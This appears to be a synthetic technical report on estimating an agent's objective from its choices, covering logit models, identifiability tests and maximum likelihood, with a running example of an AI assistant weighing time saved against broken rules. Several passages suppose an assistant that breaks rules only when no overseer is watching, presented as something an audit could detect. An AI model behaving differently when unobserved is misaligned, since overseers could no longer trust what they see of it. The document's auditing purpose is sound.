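# Inferring an agent's objective from noisy choices: Fisher-information query design and the limits of identifiability

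## Inferring an objective from noisy choices

Inferring an objective from choices is a statistical problem. An observer offers an agent sets of options, records which option the agent picks from each set, and estimates how much the agent values the attributes that differ between options. Transport economists do this with commuters who choose between car, bus and subway, and food scientists do it with tasters who compare two samples at a time. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to AI systems.

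Each query offers the agent a set of options, and the observer sees only which one the agent picks. The observer wants to estimate the utility weights, θ, a short list of numbers that give the value to the agent of one unit of each attribute. The utility of an option is the weighted sum of its attributes. The agent usually picks the option with the highest utility, but it makes errors, so a single pick is weak evidence and the observer has to rely on how often the agent picks each option. Some queries reveal far more about θ than others. Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data constrain an unknown number, lets the observer compare queries before asking them.

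Unlike a thermostat's objective, a large language model's is not written down where anyone can look it up. Developers adjust billions of parameters until the model's outputs score well in training, but the training target is an unreliable guide to what the finished model will choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and had them start work on whichever they picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting a list alphabetically, than when it was creative, although training often rewards tedious work. They also tended to avoid real-estate tasks, for no obvious reason in their training. A mundane cause may still turn up, since the argument rests on what training generally rewards, but developers who cannot predict such preferences have to measure them.

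Knowing what a model prefers matters partly for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that prefers some tasks may put less effort into others, or may work against its user when it acts on its own. They add that preferences may bear on the welfare of AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which fitted utilities to language models, is motivated by safety, because the danger from a capable system depends on what it is inclined to do as well as on what it can do. Such audits are still uncommon. *IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to models already trained on human feedback, and reports that earlier researchers had seldom done so. "Objective" and "value" here describe a disposition to pick some things over others, so none of this requires a view on whether a model feels anything.

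### A running example

Suppose an assistant chooses between plans for a job, and the plans differ in how many minutes they save and how many rules they break. The assistant's true weights, which the observer does not know, are θ = (0.5, −2), so each minute saved adds 0.5 units of utility and each broken rule subtracts 2.

When a query has two options, all that matters is the difference vector z, the attributes of the first option minus those of the second. Two queries recur in this report.

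- Query P offers a plan that saves 4 more minutes than the alternative and breaks one more rule: z = (4, 1). The difference in utility is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = 0.
- Query Q offers 2 more minutes and no extra violation: z = (2, 0). The difference in utility is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The weights imply an exchange rate of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 minutes per violation. An overseer would probably want this number most, because it is the point at which the assistant starts to favour breaking a rule.

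### The logit choice rule

To get choice probabilities from utilities, we need a model of the agent's errors. The standard model adds noise to the utility uᵢ of each option i, and the agent picks the option with the largest uᵢ + τεᵢ. Each εᵢ is drawn independently for each option at each choice from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The temperature τ sets the size of the noise.

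There are two reasons to assume Gumbel noise instead of the usual normal noise. The first comes from psychology. Suppose an agent looking at an option receives many small stimuli. If it registers their average, the noise is normal, but if it registers the strongest, the noise is Gumbel for most ordinary kinds of stimulus. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this argument to work from 1967. The second reason is convenience, because Gumbel noise gives a simple formula.

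Take two options and let d = (u₁ − u₂)/τ, the utility difference measured in units of noise. Suppose that ε₁ happens to equal x. The first option then wins if ε₂ falls below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). Multiply this by the density of ε₁ at x, which is exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and add up over all values of x. The substitution t = exp(−x) turns the sum into an easy integral:

P(first) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

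The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ(d). With weighted attributes, d = θ·z/τ, where θ·z is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of z.

Nothing much changes with more options. Each rival j contributes one more factor of the same kind, exp(−t · exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ)), and the integral gives

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over every option in the query, i included. This is the logit choice rule. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets there by a shortcut: the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is itself a Gumbel variable, so all the rivals together count as one opponent and the two-option result applies.

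In the running example with τ = 1, the assistant picks the first plan in query P with probability σ(0) = 0.5 and the first plan in query Q with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If a single query offers both of these plans and the alternative each was compared with, the exponentials are 1 for P's plan, 2.718 for Q's plan and 1 for the alternative, so the probabilities are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The odds of Q's plan against the alternative are still 2.718 to 1, as in query Q.

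That last property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds for every query under the logit rule and is the rule's weakness. Adding an exact copy of Q's plan to query Q cuts the alternative's share from 0.269 to 0.155, although a sensible agent would treat the two copies as one plan. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* addresses the same problem in housing, where two homes in one community share features that the analyst never observes, so their noise terms are not independent.

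### Where the rule comes from

Ernst Zermelo proposed the two-option form of the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes its use in taste tests, including a comparison of roast pork from hogs on different diets. Each item has a positive "worth" π, and the taster picks item i over item j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting π = exp(u/τ) recovers the logit rule for two options. In the original model, each item has its own worth, unrelated to the others. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry, A. Springall later made the logarithm of the worth a weighted sum of the item's attributes, so the analyst estimates these utility weights.

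In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the many-option formula without any noise terms. He started from the axiom that removing an option leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. For example, if an agent picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it must pick A with probability 2/3 when offered only A and B. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce the short proof that only the formula with worths satisfies this axiom for every subset.

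McFadden (1972) brought the derivation from utility with Gumbel noise into economics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and it won him a Nobel prize. The background paper to the award, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), points out that he interpreted the same formula differently from psychologists such as Luce. They saw choice as random in itself, whereas McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the noise represents what the analyst does not know about people and options.

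A language model writes by assigning a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the probabilities follow the logit rule exactly, with the scores as utilities. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes software that draws the token by adding Gumbel noise to each score and taking the largest, as in the derivation above.

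The match holds only for answers of one token. If a model writes out its reasoning first, it samples many tokens before its final answer, and the logit rule is again an assumption for that answer. The temperature in the choice rule also need not equal the sampler's temperature setting. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities multiplied by an unknown constant, so the constant and the setting affect the choices only through their ratio.

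The main alternative is normal noise, which L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 and Mazeika and colleagues use for language models. According to Bradley, the two models give very similar results in practice, so for most purposes the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

### Likelihood, temperature and identifiability

If the observer knew the two probabilities in the example exactly, they could calculate both weights. Under the logit rule, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal θ·z/τ. For query Q, the log-odds are ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, and since z = (2, 0) and τ = 1, the weight on minutes is 0.5. For query P, the log-odds are 0, so four times the weight on minutes plus the weight on violations equals zero, and the weight on violations is −2.

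A real observer has only a finite list of choices, and compares candidate objectives by their likelihood. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that an agent with those weights would have made exactly the recorded choices. Suppose the assistant answers query P ten times and chooses each option five times. Under the true weights, each answer has probability 0.5, so the likelihood is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Under the rival weights (0.5, −1), which halve the penalty for rule-breaking, the assistant would choose the first option with probability 0.731, so the likelihood is 0.731⁵ × 0.269⁵, or about 0.00029. The recorded choices are 3.3 times as probable under the true weights, which is some evidence against the rival but far from conclusive.

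Temperature determines how strongly a difference in utility affects behaviour. At τ = 0.25 the assistant takes the better plan in query Q 98 per cent of the time, but at τ = 4 it does so only 56 per cent of the time. In query P the plans have equal utility, so the probability of choosing either one is 0.5 at any temperature. Many authors use the inverse, β = 1/τ, which is large when the agent is consistent.

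Some features of an objective cannot be learned from any number of choices. A quantity is identifiable if any two objectives that give the same choice probabilities on the allowed queries also agree on that quantity. The absolute level of utility is not identifiable, because adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The size of the weights is not identifiable either, because an assistant with weights (1, −4) and τ = 2 behaves exactly like one with weights (0.5, −2) and τ = 1 on every query. Both assistants trade 4 minutes for one violation, and this exchange rate is identifiable here.

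Statisticians handle this by convention. Bradley makes the worths add up to one, while Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, fix the worth of one option. In the running example the convention is τ = 1, which measures utility in units of the agent's own noise. The words "on the allowed queries" also matter, because an observer who could ask only query Q would learn about minutes but nothing about rules.

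### Learning an agent's preferences and learning people's

Developers use the same mathematics to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function to those choices with the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit is a logistic regression on feature differences, as it is for the assistant's plans. They also note that only differences in reward are identifiable.

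During training, people make the choices, and developers push the model towards the reward fitted to those choices. Here the trained model makes the choices, and the observer wants to know what objective it ended up with. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating a reward model fitted to human feedback, which guides what a language model writes, as a record of the language model's own values. A second line of work uses choices to tell an AI agent what its user wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent predicted people's later decisions either from 13 of their earlier choices or from instructions they had written. The choices worked better for about half of the subjects, and the instructions for a quarter. In this work too, the objective belongs to a person, who can be asked about it and can object to the answer.

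Choice data from language models also differ from human data. Human annotators disagree with one another, and Bradley recommends small comparisons partly because tasters get tired. A language model will answer the same query a thousand times with no memory of its earlier answers. Wang and colleagues put 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of occupational tasks to each of 20 models, and the whole study cost about $800 in model use. When a model's parameters are public, the observer can sometimes skip the sampling, as Buchanan and Foster did by reading the scores for each option directly from the model. Those scores are not available for the leading commercial models, so for these they used repeated choices and maximum likelihood, as they would have with human subjects.

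## Checking what a set of queries can reveal

Repeating the same queries to a language model, even a thousand times, cannot reveal a part of the objective that those queries leave untested. The observer can check for such gaps before collecting any data, because the check uses only the options in each query. It applies to one-shot choices at a fixed temperature, which is τ = 1 in the examples below.

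### The rank test

The difference vectors of the two-option queries form the rows of a matrix Z, which has one column per attribute. For queries P and Q, the rows are (4, 1) and (2, 0). The rank of Z is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The utility weights are identifiable exactly when the rank equals the number of weights. Here both are 2, so P and Q are enough to identify the weights.

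The proof uses the fact that the logistic function rises everywhere, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one value of the log-odds, θ·z/τ. Suppose that two sets of weights, θ and θ′, give the same probabilities on every query. Then θ·z = θ′·z for every row z, so the difference v = θ − θ′ satisfies Zv = 0. If the rank of Z equals the number of weights, the only solution is v = 0, so θ and θ′ are the same. If the rank is lower, there is also a non-zero solution v, so θ and θ + v are different objectives that give the same choice probabilities. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) proves a more general version that allows for known constraints on the weights. The proof works for any curve that rises everywhere, so the test also applies to Thurstone's normal noise.

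Repeating a query or swapping its two options does not raise the rank, so an observer estimating ten weights needs at least ten different two-option queries. A query with k options can raise the rank by up to k − 1, because under the logit rule the log-odds between any two options depend only on their own utilities. The three-option query in the previous section, which offered P's plan, Q's plan and the alternative, identifies both weights by itself.

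The test uses only the differences between the options in each query. If utility is a weighted sum, replacing plans that save 10 and 6 minutes with plans that save 14 and 10 doesn't change the result, because both pairs differ by 4 minutes. Payró and Piermont (2024) argue similarly in *Modeling the Modeler* that, when agents choose without error, an analyst should value two experiments equally if they allow the same inferences about a subject's utility.

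If a set of queries passes the test, exact choice probabilities would determine the weights. A finite set of answers may still yield no finite estimate of them. The next section covers this problem, called separation.

### Constants and attributes that never differ

If both options in every query have the same value of some attribute, its column in Z is all zeros and its weight could be anything. The usual remedy is to add queries in which the attribute differs, but the problem can be hard to spot. Suppose the observer gives the first ten minutes saved and any later minutes separate weights, suspecting that the assistant cares less about the later ones. If no plan on offer saves more than ten minutes, the column for later minutes is all zeros.

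Some attributes belong to the situation, so they are the same for every option. For example, a human overseer is either watching or not, whichever plan the assistant picks. The observer therefore cannot learn from choices between plans how much the assistant values being watched, but can learn whether being watched changes its other weights. To test this, the observer adds a third attribute, equal to the number of rules broken if someone is watching and zero otherwise. Query P then gives the row (4, 1, 1) with an overseer present and (4, 1, 0) without one, and query Q without an overseer gives (2, 0, 0). These three rows have rank 3, so the queries would reveal whether the assistant minds breaking rules only when someone is watching.

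No query can recover a constant added to every utility. The constant has no column in Z, so the observer can leave it out. It is harder to spot in the original Bradley-Terry model, which has one column per item and no column of zeros. Each row of Z contains one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying Z by a vector of ones gives zero. With n items, the rank of Z is therefore at most n − 1.

### Attributes that always move together

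Suppose that in every query the observer offers, the faster plan saves exactly 4 minutes for each extra rule it breaks. The rows are then all multiples of (4, 1), such as (8, 2) and (12, 3), so the rank is 1. The assistant with θ = (0.5, −2) is indifferent in every query and picks at random. An assistant with θ = (0, 0), which cares about neither time nor rules, also picks at random, as does one with θ = (−0.5, 2), which likes breaking rules and dislikes saving time, so no number of answers to these queries can distinguish the three.

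The answers rule out some objectives, including the rival weights (0.5, −1) from the likelihood example, but they don't rule out any weights of the form t × (1, −4), where t is any number. Adding query Q distinguishes the three assistants, because they pick its first plan with probabilities 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269.

Queries built from realistic plans risk this failure. Shortcuts tend to save time because they skip a rule, so the two attributes vary together in natural options, and the observer may have to construct artificial options in which they vary separately. Checking the columns two at a time can miss dependencies among three or more. If the attributes are minutes saved in writing code, minutes saved in testing it and total minutes saved, no column need be a multiple of another, yet the third is the sum of the first two. The rank test detects this dependence, which the observer can remove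 by dropping the total.

A subtler case arises when the observer also gives each plan its own score, to allow for anything the weighted attributes leave out. Raising the weight on minutes by 1 and lowering each plan's score by the number of minutes it saves leaves every utility unchanged, so choices cannot separate the weight from the scores. Yan (2025) uses this as a simple example of failure in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that item utilities absorb any attribute that stays fixed from one comparison to the next.

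Attributes that change between comparisons can avoid the problem. Yan's model generalises home advantage in sport, where the same two teams meet at different grounds. For a language model, the counterpart is the order in which the prompt lists the options. The observer can add a "position" attribute that is 1 for the option listed first and 0 for the other. Asking P and Q in one order only gives the rows (4, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which are too few to determine three weights. Asking P in the other order as well adds (−4, −1, 1) and brings the rank to 3, so the observer can distinguish a preference for fast plans from a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

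### Items that no query connects

When each item has its own utility, a comparison graph can be used instead of the matrix. The graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that appear together in a query. If it splits into separate groups, adding 10 to every utility in one group changes no choice probability. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that no amount of data can then rank an item in one group against an item in another. With n items in K groups, the rank of the matrix is n − K. Each query that links two groups raises the rank by one, so K − 1 well-chosen queries are enough to connect all the items.

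When items share attributes, a set of queries can identify the weights without linking all the items. Li and Xu give an example with four items whose attributes are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agent compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, but never compares items from different pairs. The difference vectors are (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have rank 2, so both weights are identifiable. The observer can then predict choices between items from different pairs. That prediction assumes that the same weights apply to both pairs and that nothing else affects the choices, which the observer cannot check with these two queries. A query comparing items across the pairs could check it, so it is worth asking even though the rank test does not require it.

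A connected graph also does not guarantee that the queries can identify the agent's objective when utility depends on attributes. If the assistant compares every pair of three plans with attributes (0, 0), (4, 1) and (8, 2), the graph is connected, but the attribute differences are all multiples of (4, 1), so their rank is only 1.

Connectedness is also only a minimum requirement. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) stresses that the accuracy of maximum likelihood depends critically on the comparison graph. If only one query links two groups of ten items, an error in its estimated log-odds shifts the estimated log-odds of all hundred comparisons between the groups by the same amount.

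### Prompts and contexts

The same problem appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the two responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt. The choice probability stays the same if we add to both rewards an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. In the comparison graph, the responses to each prompt form a separate group. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to train a language model on such comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It treats rewards that differ only by some f(x) as equivalent and calls this ambiguity well known. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's output as an absolute measurement.

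Suppose an observer studies two assistants that debug code and write reports, and asks each to choose between a fast plan and a careful plan within each job. The first assistant has utilities of 3 for the fast plan and 2 for the careful plan when debugging, and 1 and 0 when writing reports. The second has the same utilities for debugging, but 6 and 5 for reports. Both pick the fast plan 73 per cent of the time in either job, even though the first would rather debug and the second would rather write reports.

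Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy in its training problem, so developers can use any of them. But an auditor who wants to know whether the assistant would steer a conversation away from one job and towards the other needs the quantity that cancels. Reading a model's scores directly, as Buchanan and Foster did, does not supply that quantity either. Adding the same number to every token's score after one prompt leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so scores from different prompts have no common zero point.

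Offering options from different contexts in one query fixes this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the Bradley-Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and they argue that comparisons across prompts can make better training data. Wang and colleagues effectively did this when they let language models pick between two different tasks. With K contexts, the observer needs at least K − 1 such queries, and they must connect all the contexts.

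A prompt that offers both jobs is itself a new context, so the observer has to assume that a debugging plan is worth as much to the assistant there as in an ordinary debugging session. Extra queries can partly check this assumption. The second assistant above should prefer fast reporting to fast debugging by 3 units of utility, and careful reporting to careful debugging by the same amount. If the two gaps differ, either the assumption or the model is wrong.

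When the weights on minutes and violations are the same in every context, the observer can pool queries from all contexts in one matrix and identify those weights without comparing options from different contexts. Only the constant for each context stays unknown.

### Finding what is still identifiable

A list of queries that fails the rank test can still reveal something about the weights. The changes to the weights that leave the choices the same are the vectors v with Zv = 0, which form the null space of Z. The observer finds them by solving this system, which has one equation per row of Z.

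Suppose plans have a third attribute, the number of times they interrupt the user, and the queries have difference vectors (4, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (6, 1, 1). The third vector is the sum of the first two, so the matrix with these rows has rank 2, but there are three weights. A vector v = (a, b, c) is in the null space if 4a + b = 0 and 2a + c = 0. Setting a = 1 gives v = (1, −4, −2), and the null space consists of all multiples of this vector.

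A contrast c·θ is a sum of the weights θ with coefficients c that the observer chooses. It is identifiable exactly when c·v = 0 for every v in the null space. If c·v is not zero for some v in the null space, moving θ along v changes the contrast but not the choice probabilities. If c·v is zero for every such v, then c is a linear combination of the rows of Z, and the same combination of the log-odds, multiplied by τ, gives c·θ.

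In the example, no single weight is identifiable, because every entry of v is non-zero. The contrast c = (0, 1, −2), which compares one violation with two interruptions, is identifiable because c·v = −4 + 4 = 0. It equals the first row minus twice the second. If the true weights are (0.5, −2, −0.5), the log-odds on those two queries are 0 and 0.5, so the contrast is 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. The observer can therefore predict, without having asked about this choice, that the assistant will break a rule to avoid two interruptions 27 per cent of the time. But the choices fit weights of (0, 0, 0.5) just as well, which would mean that the assistant likes interrupting people and cares about nothing else.

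For a large matrix, a computer can do this with a singular value decomposition, which returns perpendicular unit vectors v and the length of Zv for each. Directions where this length is zero are in the null space, and those where it is small but nonzero are identifiable in principle but hard to learn in practice. For example, the rows (4, 1) and (4.1, 1) have rank 2, but the weight on minutes is 10 times the difference between their log-odds. An error of 0.1 in that difference therefore shifts the estimate by 1, which is twice the true weight. With query Q, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds shifts the estimate by only 0.05.

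### Choosing a representative

Fitting software has to return one answer, so analysts add a constraint that picks one objective from each set of equivalent ones. When each item has its own utility, the usual choices are to fix one item's utility at zero or to make all the utilities sum to zero. Three plans with utilities 0, 1 and 3 under the first convention have utilities −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3 under the second. The conversion subtracts the average, 4/3, from each utility, which leaves the gaps between plans unchanged. A negative utility here means only that the agent likes that plan less than the average of the three, not that it dislikes the plan.

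A constraint that sets a weighted sum of the utilities to zero works only if the coefficients do not add up to zero, as Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) show in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. Requiring the first two plans to have equal utility breaks this rule, since the coefficients are 1 and −1. That constraint may be false for the agent, and the observer can still add the same constant to every utility.

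The convention also affects the margins of error that an analyst reports. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance across the estimated utilities. If the analyst instead fixes the utility of a plan that appears in few queries, every other plan's utility looks uncertain, because each estimate is then a difference from a poorly measured utility. The uncertainty about the gap between any two plans is the same under both conventions.

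These conventions are harmless because no choice depends on a common constant, but that reasoning does not cover constraints that handle collinear attributes. Suppose every query offers 3 minutes per violation, so that each row is a multiple of (3, 1). With z = (3, 1), the assistant picks the faster plan with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378, which looks like evidence of a mild preference. Because the rank is 1, many weight vectors predict the same choices, and the observer has to pick one to represent them. The observer could set the weight on violations to zero, as software does when it drops a redundant column, or set the weight on minutes to zero. Li and Xu describe a third option, which removes the part of the weights in the null space.

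| Weights | Minutes | Violations | P(faster plan), z = (3, 1) | P(first plan), query Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | −2 | 0.378 | 0.731 |
| Violations set to zero | −0.167 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| Minutes set to zero | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| Null-space part removed | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.378 | 0.426 |

All four rows give the same result for the query that the observer asked and different results for query Q. None of the three conventions recovers the assistant's liking for saved time, and two of them give that weight the wrong sign. With queries at exactly 4 minutes per violation, Li and Xu's representative is (0, 0), so an observer who treated it as the true weights would report that a rule-averse assistant has no preferences. An observer who knows one of the weights from another source can legitimately fix it at that value and infer the rest from the data. Without such knowledge,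 only a query whose difference vector is not a multiple of (3, 1) can distinguish the four rows.

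## Fitting the utility weights by maximum likelihood

Once a list of queries passes the rank test and the agent has answered them, the observer looks for the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. The likelihood is a product with one factor per answer, so it becomes tiny after a few hundred answers. Software therefore maximises its logarithm, which peaks at the same weights. Under the logit rule, the slope and curvature of this log-likelihood have simple formulas. The examples keep τ = 1.

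### The slope of the log-likelihood

Take one answer, in which the agent picked option i from a query whose options have attributes xⱼ. The logarithm of its probability is

ln P(i) = θ·xᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ),

and the log-likelihood is the sum of these terms over all answers, as Bierlaire writes it. The gradient lists its slope with respect to each weight. The first term contributes xᵢ. The derivative of the second is Σⱼ xⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ), which by the logit rule equals Σⱼ P(j)xⱼ. This is the average of the options' attributes, weighted by choice probability, and we can write it as x̄. Each answer therefore adds xᵢ − x̄ to the gradient, the attributes of the chosen option minus the attributes that the model expected.

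The three-option query from the first section offers plans with attributes (4, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0), which the assistant picks with probabilities 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The expected attributes are 2 minutes and 0.212 violations. If the assistant picks the first plan, the answer adds (2, 0.788) to the gradient, which pushes up both weights. If it picks the second, the answer adds (0, −0.212), which pushes down only the weight on violations.

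At the maximum these pushes cancel, so the plans the assistant chose save exactly as many minutes in total, and break as many rules, as expected under the fitted model. In the original Bradley-Terry model, this condition means that each item's wins equal its expected wins (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*).

### Curvature and concavity

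The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. When θ changes, P(j) changes at the rate P(j)(xⱼ − x̄), so differentiating xᵢ − x̄ once more gives

−Σⱼ P(j)(xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ,

which is minus the covariance matrix of the attributes under the choice probabilities. In the three-option query, minutes have variance 1.70, violations have variance 0.167, and their covariance is 0.424. With two options the formula shrinks to −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the probability of picking the first. The agent's actual pick does not appear anywhere in it. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that this makes efficient software easy to write, and it also means that the observer can compute the curvature at any assumed weights before asking a single question.

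Along any direction v, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the variance of v·x, summed over the answers. Variances are never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave. The variance for a query is zero only if v·x is the same for every option in it, so the sum is zero only if this holds in every query, which means Zv = 0. The log-likelihood is therefore strictly concave exactly when the rank condition holds. If the condition fails, the log-likelihood is constant along every direction in the null space of Z.

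Because the log-likelihood is concave, any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum, so fits that start from different guesses should reach the same likelihood. Concavity also suits Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to the log-likelihood at the current guess and moves to the maximum of that quadratic. Suppose the assistant picks the faster plan in 7 of 10 answers to query Q and in 5 of 10 answers to query P. Starting from (0, 0), Newton's method goes to (0.4, −1.6), then to (0.423, −1.694), and settles at (0.424, −1.695).

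A full Newton step can still overshoot. If the starting weights put the log-odds on Q at 5, the next step takes the log-odds to −39. But when the log-likelihood is strictly concave, the step always points uphill, so software can keep halving it until the log-likelihood rises.

Other algorithms maximise the same function but have weaker guarantees. Zermelo's original method for the Bradley-Terry model repeatedly replaces each item's worth with its number of wins divided by a weighted count of its comparisons. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, note that if a maximum exists, this method reaches it from any starting point, but often slowly. They also study a popular faster variant and show that it can fail to converge when it updates all the worths at once. Updating them one at a time avoids this.

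McFadden describes a method, due to Joseph Berkson, that needs less computation and can be used when an agent will answer the same query many times. The observer converts the observed frequencies to log-odds and fits the weights to them by weighted least squares. This fails if all the answers to some query agree, because the log-odds of a frequency of 1 are infinite. Maximum likelihood can still work when some queries get unanimous answers, but it has a related problem.

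### When no finite estimate exists

A strictly concave function has at most one maximum and may have none. For example, ln σ(t) is strictly concave but rises towards zero as t grows, without ever reaching it.

Suppose that the assistant picks the faster plan in all ten answers to query Q and that its ten answers to query P split evenly. It picks the faster plan in Q with probability 0.731, so it gives ten such answers in a row about 4 per cent of the time. The larger the weight on minutes, the more probable these ten answers become. The even split on P is most probable when 4 minutes exactly offset one violation, so the weight on violations must fall four times as fast as the weight on minutes rises.

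| Weights | Probability of the ten answers to Q | Probability of the ten answers to P |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −2) | 0.044 | 0.00098 |
| (1, −4) | 0.281 | 0.00098 |
| (2, −8) | 0.834 | 0.00098 |
| (5, −20) | 0.9995 | 0.00098 |

Each row has a higher likelihood than the one above it, and this would continue however many rows were added, so the estimated weight goes to plus infinity for minutes and minus infinity for violations.

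The ratio of the two weights stays at the correct 4 minutes per violation, but this is little evidence about the assistant, because P itself offers 4 minutes per violation. The ratio would tend to 4 for any mixed set of answers to P. For example, an assistant with true weights (0.5, −1), whose exchange rate is 2, would typically take the faster plan in 7 of 10 answers to P. If its answers to Q were unanimous, the likelihood would favour weights with 4a + b = 0.85, where a and b are the weights on minutes and violations, and the ratio would again tend to 4 as a grows.

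The statistical term for this pattern is separation. For each answer, let s be the chosen option's attributes minus a rejected option's, with one s for each rejected option. The data show complete separation if some direction d makes s·d positive for every s. They show quasi-complete separation if no d does this but some d makes s·d zero for some s and positive for the rest. If neither occurs, the data overlap. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) proves that, given the rank condition, a finite estimate exists exactly when the data overlap.

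Moving the weights along a separating direction raises the probability of at least one answer and lowers none, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. If the data overlap, moving far enough in any direction drives the probability of some answer towards zero, so the maximum must lie within a bounded region. In the example, the vectors are (2, 0), (4, 1) and (−4, −1). Their dot products with the direction (1, −4) are 2, 0 and 0, so the data are quasi-completely separated.

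The result for many-option queries is older. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (Mugnier, 2020) traces it to McFadden's paper on conditional logit. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that one criterion covers logit choices, rankings and models with normal or correlated noise, so replacing the logit rule with Thurstone's model will not eliminate separation.

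They also give a test for overlap that can be solved as a linear program. The data overlap exactly when some set of positive multipliers makes the vectors s add up to zero. If one of the ten answers to Q had gone the other way, the vectors would include (−2, 0) as well as (2, 0), and suitable multipliers would exist. More generally, separation is impossible if the queries with mixed answers pass the rank test by themselves.

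Running the test matters because software does not always warn the user about separation. Mugnier built a data set of 10 individuals in which the choice was 1 exactly when a single variable exceeded 0.5. One command in the statistics package Stata detected the separation, but another reported a coefficient of 592 with a standard error of 855 million.

Separation may affect only part of the objective. In a survey of 300 people about sharing health data, Sablica and colleagues found that four respondents were enough to rule out a finite estimate, because everyone with one combination of knowledge and trust had given the lowest answer. The same can happen with the extra weight on rules broken under observation, which the previous section introduced. If an assistant sometimes breaks rules when unobserved but never when observed, the estimate of that weight goes to minus infinity. An auditor would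 probably not want to discard this result as a numerical error, because it reflects a real difference in the assistant's recorded choices.

Consistent agents produce separation more often than noisy ones. At τ = 0.25, the assistant has an 83 per cent chance of giving ten identical answers to Q. An agent that never errs and is never indifferent always produces complete separation, because its own weights are a separating direction. The observer can then work out which ratios of the weights fit the answers, but not how large the weights are relative to the noise.

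### Ford's condition

When each item has its own utility, the overlap condition can be stated using a graph with an arrow from item i to item j if the agent has ever chosen i over j. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that, once a convention fixes the common constant, a finite and unique estimate exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from any item to any other. Equivalently, however we divide the items into two groups, the agent has chosen an item from each group over an item from the other at least once.

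This condition is stricter than the connectedness in the previous section, which depended only on which items the observer compared. A single item that never wins violates it. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of the 2008 NFL season, in which the Detroit Lions lost every game.

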